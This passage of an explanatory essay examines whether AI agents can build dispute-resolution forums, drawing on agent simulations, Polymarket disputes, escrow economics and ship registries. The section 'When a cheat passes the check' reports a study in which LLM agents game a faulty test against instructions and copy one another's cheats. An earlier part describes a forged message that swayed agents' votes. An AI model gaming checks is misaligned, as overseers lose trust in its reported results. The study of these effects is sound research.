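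Agents approved the immediate removal 8% of the time and the deferred one 55% of the time. About two-thirds of those voting on the deferred version from its summary mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it. When Rehm showed agents the full code instead, approval fell to 4% and 35%, respectively, and a larger share of voters mentioned the removal.

A follow-up separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim.

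| | Ballot names the victim | Ballot doesn't name the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal in a future crisis | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing had a larger effect than naming the agent to be removed, and naming mainly affected that agent's own vote. Approval dropped from 54% to 15% when the ballot identified the voter as the agent to be removed, but only from 56% to 51% when it identified another agent.

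Some of this discounting is reasonable, because the crisis might never come. During the games, agents passed 66 deferred removal laws, and the group later removed somebody in 24 cases (36%). But the voters seem to have discounted the harm by more than that rate justifies. Approval was 52 percentage points lower for laws that removed an agent immediately than for matching laws that protected the same agent. Scaling that drop by 36% gives an expected drop of about 19 points for deferred removal, but the actual drop was 8. The comparison is rough, because the voters had no figure for how likely a crisis was.

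A forum clause also has no effect until a dispute arises. In the database example, a buyer's agent that tests the contract only against today's facts would count a $10 discount but miss the effect of the seller-friendly panel. If the seller then takes the $400 and delivers nothing, the clause costs the buyer $360 on average.

A better test would run the contract through several scenarios. For the database job, there might be three: the seller does the work, the seller does nothing, or the seller does the work and the buyer disputes it anyway. The software could then warn the agent that its principal stands to lose $360 if the seller does nothing. Rehm's results suggest that such a specific warning would work better than a general one that one party might lose money, though nobody seems to have tried this with contracts.

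Testing rules against possible futures would also catch ones that don't work. One group passed a law to top up poor agents' accounts, but its code never deducted the fish from the treasury. The dry run missed the mistake because no agent was poor at the time. Whenever an agent qualified, the software would cancel the payment because it created fish out of nothing. An escrow program tested only on successful deliveries could fail the same way at its first dispute.

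The text agents read when they vote can matter as much as the law. When fish were too scarce to support five agents, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note praising sacrifice for the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note telling them to put their own survival first. In a separate test, Rehm forged an official correction that falsely claimed fish were scarce and the victim had agreed to go. It raised one model's approval of the removal from 3 votes in 40 to 37 in 40. Whoever writes agents' instructions, or can slip messages into their discussions, may therefore have more influence over the rules than the agents that vote on them.

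### Rules in plain language and groups of hundreds

Rules can also help when no software enforces them. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated another fishery, in which agents had to work out how their fishing affected the lake. Each started with a short statement of belief, either cooperative or selfish. In each round, the agents proposed rules in ordinary language and voted for one. They could see how well others were doing and pay to punish one another.

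The researchers then switched off parts of the system. They stopped each run after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved. Groups lasted about 16 rounds on average when they could neither vote on a rule nor see others' results, 18 when they could only see others' results, and 27 when they could only vote. Among groups that started out selfish, those that could only vote lasted 38 rounds, longer than those with the full system. Seeing others' results can harm a fishery, because for a while the agent who overfishes does best. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted 17 rounds, compared with 32 for groups on the other models tested.

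A forum for a whole market would need rules that work for far more than five agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models cooperative or selfish instructions and had them write strategies as code for three games about shared benefits or resources. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more.

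Groups of four agents ended up at 65%, 57% and 91% in the three games, where 0% is the worst possible total result and 100% is the best. Groups of 64 ended up at 4%, 23% and 15%, and most of their users had switched to selfish instructions. One agent's restraint makes little difference in a group of 64, so selfish strategies spread more easily. These agents couldn't talk, identify one another or make rules, so the experiment shows why large groups need institutions, but not whether agents could build them.

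### When a cheat passes the check

Agents in a large market could also learn from one another how to get around the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, with designs fixed in advance, using 20,111 simulated agents on six models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

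Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop the agents that saw them from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The rejected cheats still contained code that passed the faulty test, which honest code couldn't pass. Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

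Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network and labelled nothing as accepted. In later rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents he had planted stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In a team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

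Vaid told some agents working alone, in a single sentence, that code passing the tests would be accepted. Although none of these agents had seen anyone cheat, 30 out of 68 did, compared with 4 out of 68 who weren't told this. This is the result that matters most for contracts, because an escrow contract that pays once a test script approves the work sets much the same condition.

These results also complicate the earlier calculations about forums. The automated panel in the database example caught 80% of failures, but if a seller copies a trick known to fool the panel, the buyer's chance of a refund could be close to zero. Publishing rulings lets buyers' agents compare forums, but it could also teach sellers' agents the tricks. A forum might have to withhold the details until it had fixed the check.

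Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming task with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different in trade. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### An escrow system on Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, at least one AI agent appears to have designed a forum for disputes. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post of 7 February 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened that January. In the post, an agent's account announced an "Agent Escrow Protocol" with an escrow contract, arbitrators who put up a stake, and a policy engine, which usually means software that checks actions against preset rules.

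The escrow announcement was very probably a contest entry. Circle's *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026) announced the contest on 3 February, and the company offered $30,000 in prizes. Agents had to post their entries in Moltbook's "usdc" community, where the escrow announcement appeared. Arc House's event page lists a category for novel smart contracts and a deadline of 8 February, the day after the post. The account also wrote "I am submitting".

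People therefore chose the prize, the categories and the deadline. The instructions for agents, ClawHub's *Usdc Hackathon*, specified how to format the title. It isn't clear whether somebody also told this agent to enter or told it what to build. The account name doesn't prove that an agent wrote the post either. 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take over an agent on the site and post as it. According to Fortune (2026), researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and one of them had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

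Even when an agent did write its own posts, its owner had a lot of influence. Dube and colleagues inspected the software that most Moltbook agents use and concluded that an agent's output depended mainly on its identity files, its instructions and whatever text was in its context.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using the escrow system to settle a dispute. The contest's instructions called for transactions on a test network, where tokens have no real value. The contest gives somewhat better evidence that agents can run a procedure together. Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) reports that agents evaluated the entries and voted, with no human judges. Wang (2026), in *Circle USDC Hackathon Winners Show AI Agents Can Run Full Competitions*, counted more than 1,800 votes on over 200 entries, but people had written the rules for the vote.

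Another Moltbook account, Themis, offers escrow with real money. GPT-4o both checks the work and rules on any dispute, so a party that objects to the first decision goes back to the same judge. Themis charges its 1% fee only when the money goes to the seller, which gives it a reason to favour sellers. On the $400 database job, it would earn $4 by approving the work and nothing by ordering a refund. Its description doesn't give the number of cases it has decided.

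Building a forum is much easier than getting anyone to use it. After a different contest for agents, one team admitted in *What I'd Build Differently*, "We built a verification system but never verified anyone." The team was more impressed by an online casino for agents, which had hosted 497 real games.

### How to tell whether a forum works

To show that agents had built a working forum, researchers would first need evidence that agents designed it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible test of autonomy. A person may set a broad goal, but the agents must make most of the decisions. By that standard, the contest wouldn't disqualify the Moltbook escrow system, but researchers would need evidence from its agent's logs that the agent chose the design. Lee and colleagues also require a society of agents to have a large population, shared rules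 and members with their own objectives, and they think no existing system fully qualifies.

The forum would also need users who have different owners, real money at stake and other forums to choose from. If they kept using it after any prizes or subsidies ended, that would be good evidence that they found it useful. But it wouldn't show that the forum was accurate, since sellers might like it for reasons other than accuracy.

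Researchers could measure accuracy with test purchases. They could act as both buyer and seller in 200 small jobs, do half of them properly and half not at all, and dispute every one. Suppose the forum ordered refunds for 90 of the 100 failures and 5 of the 100 good jobs. The refund rates would differ by 85 percentage points, give or take about 7, which is above the 75 needed to keep the seller honest in the database example. At $4 a job, the test would tie up at most $800, plus fees. Running the same jobs through a forum with rules written by a lawyer would show whether the agents' rules were better.

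A harder test would be to plant a trick that fools the forum, as Vaid did with his teams, and let other agents see it succeed. In a forum that works, the agents would change the rules before many of them copied the trick. The researchers should also check whether a principal who loses can find out why and reach a person with the power to change the result. Themis's description doesn't mention such a person.

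## Can a private forum put agents beyond the reach of human courts?

Themis, the escrow service on Moltbook, can return a buyer's $400 without a court's help because it already holds the money. If a forum could enforce all its rulings that way, nobody would need to ask a judge to enforce one, and judges would have few chances to check how the forum decides.

### What a forum can enforce by itself

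A private forum can enforce its rulings without bailiffs by confiscating a deposit, holding the payment until it rules, excluding the loser from a platform, or publishing the loser's record so that others refuse to trade with it.

Suppose an agent has left a $100 deposit with a forum, and its owner can gain $1,000 by breaking a contract. Even if the forum catches every breach, the owner comes out $900 ahead, so the deposit won't deter this one unless the agent would also lose future trade worth at least $900. Suppose honest trade earns $50 a deal. If a dollar from the next deal is worth 90 cents today, all future deals are worth $50 × 0.9/0.1 = $450, and breaking the contract is still profitable. If that dollar is worth 95 cents today, future deals are worth $950, which is just enough to deter the breach.

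Real forums also miss some breaches, and an excluded agent may be able to trade elsewhere. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *D* the deposit, *F* the value of all future trade, *x* the share of that trade the agent would lose, and *p* the chance that the forum catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p*(*D* + *xF*) ≥ *G*.

With *p* = 0.8 and future trade worth $2,000, an agent that would lose all of that trade expects to lose $1,680 by cheating, so it stays honest. If it can take half its trade to other platforms, it expects to lose only $880, so it cheats. Exclusion worked on New York's diamond dealers because they had almost nowhere else to trade. For an agent whose owner can register a new one, *x* is close to zero, and the deposit would have to be $1,250 to deter cheating.

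Holding the payment in escrow works better, because a seller who does nothing never receives the money. But escrow covers only the price. If the seller's agent in the $400 database job wipes the buyer's only copy of its customer records and causes a $10,000 loss, the forum can return only the $400. To recover the other $9,600, the buyer needs a court that can reach the seller's bank account.

Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* argues that a blockchain program can transfer the tokens it holds, but the winner of a ruling needs a state's help to reach other assets or compel a loser who resists. Kleros accepts that its rulings aren't always enforced automatically. It suggests that anonymous parties and one-off deals may need a smart contract, while other users can rely on courts or on the loser's own reasons to comply.

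A forum can therefore do without courts only if both sides deposit in advance everything they might owe, or would lose enough future trade by defaulting. Few sellers would lock up $10,000 to win a $400 job, so these conditions limit which deals can avoid the courts.

### When the judges have something to gain

The people who vote on a dispute need a deterrent too. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in prediction markets, where traders bet on events and somebody has to rule on what happened. Suppose a ruling needs a fraction *α* of the votes, and a corrupt ruling could earn the voters behind it up to *π*. Corruption doesn't pay if those voters would lose stakes worth at least *π*, so the total stake behind the dispute must be at least *π*/*α*. If a ruling needs 65% of the votes, a dispute where corrupt voters could gain $1,000 needs about $1,538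 in stakes, and one where they could gain $10 million needs about $15.4 million.

Liu and colleagues compared this requirement with the stakes behind UMA, whose token holders rule on disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket. In 24 of 3,029 disputed markets, the requirement exceeded all the available stakes combined.

Even if the stakes were large enough, no higher authority in UMA could declare a majority wrong and confiscate its stake. A corrupt majority mainly risks a fall in the price of its tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that the fall could feed on itself, because a lower price makes the next attack cheaper.

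Liu and colleagues propose letting losers appeal to a more trusted reviewer. The original payout would stand, but the reviewer could confiscate the stakes of voters who had ruled wrongly and use them to compensate the victims. In their baseline simulation, 99% of the markets with enough stake needed no more than about $120 in rewards to attract voters, so voting would be affordable. But their guarantee assumes that somebody appeals every corrupt ruling and that the reviewer decides correctly, so the reviewer is the one who has to be accountable.

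### Polymarket's disputed rulings

Polymarket traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Afterwards, somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the outcome stands. An objection can restart the process, and another can send the question to UMA's token holders, who usually decide within days.

Most proposed outcomes are not disputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. In more than half of the 3,323 past UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined, voters decided that the proposal had come too early, which is usually an innocent mistake.

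Two disputes in 2025 were far more contentious. One was over a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. In March, somebody proposed resolving the market as "yes", although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but the token holders upheld it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder cast many of the "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

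It is less clear whether anyone attacked the vote. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a pseudonymous user who blamed negligence. He said the deciding voters were the large holders who vote in every dispute, and that most of them had ties to UMA's team. He also said these voters didn't trade on Polymarket but had ignored a clarification of the rules. The public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Either way, no higher body within the system could correct the ruling for the losing traders.

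In July 2025, Polymarket traders disputed whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. More than $160 million depended on the answer, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Traders alleged manipulation after the ruling, but UMA's co-founder told a reporter there was no evidence of it, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. This ruling is harder to call wrong, because people disagreed about what counts as a suit. Liu and colleagues exclude such markets from their guarantee, because it is unfair to confiscate a voter's stake for missing the truth when the question has no single right answer.

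The votes are highly concentrated. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and the 13 largest had more than the 65% needed to pass a ruling. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. A voter known as Scout, whom a UMA group removed over manipulation allegations, admitted regularly voting on markets in which he held positions. He said the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons" without one.

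In August 2025, UMA changed the system so that only approved addresses may propose outcomes, though anyone can still dispute them, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains. The new system also lets Polymarket's administrator adjust the bonds, the waiting periods and the list of approved proposers, according to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket's Response*.

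This change addressed premature proposals but left the votes with the same token holders. More than 1,150 markets went to arbitration between January and mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025. In June the token holders had to decide whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that the market was worth $345 million and that nine holders controlled half the voting power.

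### Who answers for a token holders' ruling?

Polymarket's use of anonymous voters hasn't kept the company out of court. In July 2026 two traders sued it and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in a New York state court. They had bet that the company Strategy would sell some of its bitcoin by the end of May. Strategy reported selling 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, but the market paid out on "no". The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) and The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describe the complaint, which alleges breach of contract and deceptive practices. Whatever the court decides, the traders were able to identify a company and a person to sue.

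Even earlier, in January 2022, Polymarket agreed to pay American regulators a $1.4 million penalty for offering unregistered contracts, and the order barred it from serving American users. Chepkova writes that Polymarket's move to UMA later that year strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the US derivatives regulator's jurisdiction. The move looks a little like evasion, although a legal advantage doesn't prove a motive. That argument was no longer enough when Polymarket wanted American customers back, so in late 2025 it returned by buying a licensed exchange for $112 million. It now operates under federal oversight.

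As far as anyone has reported, the voters and traders in these disputes were people, not AI agents. The cases still show that a court or regulator can reach the company that uses a forum, even when the forum hides its judges. A market that no company runs would be harder to reach. Gaur and Feehily (2026) note in *Arbitrable Disputes in the Metaverse* that awards are difficult to enforce against organisations that token holders govern.

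### A landlord, three jurors and a Mexican court

The winner of a private dispute sometimes wants a court involved. In September 2020 two people in Mexico signed a lease that required a human arbitrator to refer any dispute to Kleros and incorporate its decision into his award. The landlord filed a claim, and the arbitrator sent the case to Kleros on 3 November. Three jurors ruled for the landlord, and Kleros sent the arbitrator their decision on 23 November. He signed an award in Guadalajara four days later.

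On 28 May 2021 a Mexican court agreed to enforce the award. Virues writes in *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* that the court found nothing in the clause or the proceedings contrary to any statute and ordered enforcement by public force. Virues is a lawyer who completed a Kleros fellowship, and the company published his account on its blog. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* is more cautious, noting that the court enforced the human arbitrator's award and that the part containing the decision didn't mention Kleros.

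A reader commented below that article that the tenant apparently didn't contest enforcement, and that courts often approve uncontested awards without looking at them closely. So the case doesn't show what a judge would do if the losing party objected that anonymous strangers had decided against him.

A Kleros ruling without the human arbitrator would be harder to enforce abroad. The New York Convention covers awards made in a particular country, but a blockchain jury isn't based in one. A court may also refuse to enforce an award if the loser had no proper chance to present a case. The human arbitrator tied the award to a country and signed it. But if he copied the jurors' decision without examining it, he added little accountability, much like an arbitrator who signs an AI's draft without reading it.

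Commercial parties may not want a forum that courts can't supervise. In 1985 Belgium stopped its courts from annulling arbitration awards when no party had a link to the country. The change was supposed to appeal to businesses, but most avoided arbitrating there because they couldn't have a bad award annulled. Belgium repealed the law in 1998. This is good evidence that businesses don't generally try to escape court supervision, at least when both sides have lawyers and a lot to lose. Someone whose AI agent is buying a $4 service has much less reason to care whether a court can review the outcome.

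### The example of ship registries

Shipowners have been choosing among authorities for much longer than blockchain users have. A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and countries with open registries let foreign-owned ships fly their flags with few nationality requirements. An owner in Greece can register a ship in Liberia, perhaps for lower taxes and more freedom in hiring crew. The owner makes this choice, as with a forum clause, and the crew and the coastal towns that an oil spill could reach have no say in it.

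The ten largest open registries held 55% of the world's merchant tonnage in 2025, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025). Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone accounted for about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, based on figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026).

Not all open registries have poor standards, however. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection records and whether they have ratified safety and labour conventions. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had no more than one potential weakness. The association's members choose the flags, and ratifying a labour convention doesn't prove that a crew gets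 paid. Still, the ratings suggest that the most popular registries aren't necessarily the most negligent.

Port inspections are probably part of the reason. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, and other regions later did the same. Inspectors can board a ship in port, whatever its flag, and detain it if it is unsafe or its crew's conditions break international rules. European inspectors also check ships more often if their flag has a bad record. A lax flag can therefore keep a ship in port for days, which gives registries a reason to protect their records. Countries with ports regained some control over foreign ships this way, while owners could still choose their flag.

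That control has gaps. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* describes how "flag-hopping", in which ships keep changing registries, and the "shadow fleet" grew as sanctions tightened. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* reports that the UN's shipping agency is working on registration guidelines, partly to deal with fraudulent registrations.

AI agents could be much harder to control than ships. *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) notes that every merchant ship must be registered in some country. No comparable rule covers agents. A ship also has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, and its owner can't copy it overnight. An agent that sells data for digital tokens may never handle anything that an inspector can detain. But a forum clause gives less freedom than a ship's flag in one respect, because it covers only disputes between the parties who agreed to it and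 doesn't replace the law that governs everything else they do.

### Where states can still reach an agent

States can often reach an agent through the companies it depends on, much as they can reach a ship in port. An agent needs computing power and usually a way to turn its earnings into something its owner can use, and states can give orders to most of the companies that provide these.

| Who the state can act against | What it can do | When that fails |
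|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Sue, fine or prosecute | The owner is unknown or has no money |
| The model provider | Order it to close an account or hand over records | The agent runs on a model that anyone can download |
| The hosting company | Order it to shut down a server | A copy runs abroad or on the owner's own machine |
| The exchange that swaps tokens for ordinary money | Require identity checks and freeze accounts | The agent never cashes out, or uses an exchange that ignores the order |
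| The stablecoin issuer | Order it to block an address | The agent has already swapped its stablecoins for a token that nobody can freeze |
| The platform or forum operator | Fine it or bar it from the market | Nobody operates the program |

The last problem has already come up in court. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an American appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning certain programs used in Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The court reasoned that the programs weren't anyone's property because nobody could change or control them. The ruling concerned one sanctions law, and a legislature could write a broader one, but even then nobody could carry out an order to change the programs.

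If the owner is unknown, these powers work best on large sums that move slowly. Suppose an agent cheats a buyer out of $5 million in stablecoins. The buyer can afford investigators and lawyers, and a court may be able to get the address blocked before the agent moves the money. If the loss is $1,000, the lawyers would cost more than the buyer could recover, and the agent could swap its tokens within minutes.

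Freezing the $5 million may stop an anonymous owner from spending it, but it doesn't hold any person accountable for the fraud, and the owner can start another agent. It also doesn't automatically return the money to the victim. Records from the model provider or an exchange are more useful because they may help identify the owner.

It would be easier to identify an agent's owner before the deal. Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* describes a record for each transaction that can include proof of the parties' identities, what each agent had permission to do, and the conditions for releasing escrow. It also connects disputes to the American Arbitration Association. But these features are all optional, and parties who don't want a court to find them are the most likely to leave out their identities. Platforms or payment companies could require the identity record, as ports require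 a ship's papers.

Courts' existing powers look sufficient against agents with known owners in most disputes large enough to justify using those powers. They don't look like enough against an agent that has no identifiable owner, runs a downloaded model on private hardware, trades only digital goods and keeps its earnings in tokens nobody can freeze. Nobody seems to have counted how many agents operate this way.

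### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of agent disputes decided by forums in which no identifiable human can be held accountable for the agent's conduct. Researchers should measure this share by both number and value. Suppose forums decide 9,000 disputes over $4 purchases between anonymous agents, and 1,000 disputes over $400 jobs between agents with known owners. Nobody is accountable in 90% of the disputes, but those disputes account for only $36,000 of the $436,000 total, or about 8%. Polymarket shows the opposite pattern, since very few of its markets go to a vote but a single market can be worth $345 million.

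Comparing the two shares would also help to distinguish drift from evasion. A high share by number but not by value would suggest that people had left small disputes to anonymous forums because anything better cost too much. A high share by value would be more worrying. Parties to a $1 million deal can easily afford to identify themselves and pay for an arbitrator, so cost probably wouldn't explain why they hadn't.

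To estimate how often nobody can be held legally responsible for a losing agent, researchers could draw a random sample of rulings and try to deliver legal papers to each losing agent's owner. This would be more reliable than asking forums whether they know who owns each agent, because a name on a form may be false or belong to a company with no assets. If researchers found nobody responsible in about 10% of 400 cases, the true share of such rulings would probably be between 7% and 13%. To estimate these rulings' share of the money in dispute, they would have to sample large disputes more heavily, because a few of them could account for most of the total. They would also need platforms' private records, since the disputes visible on public blockchains are the most likely to involve anonymous agents.
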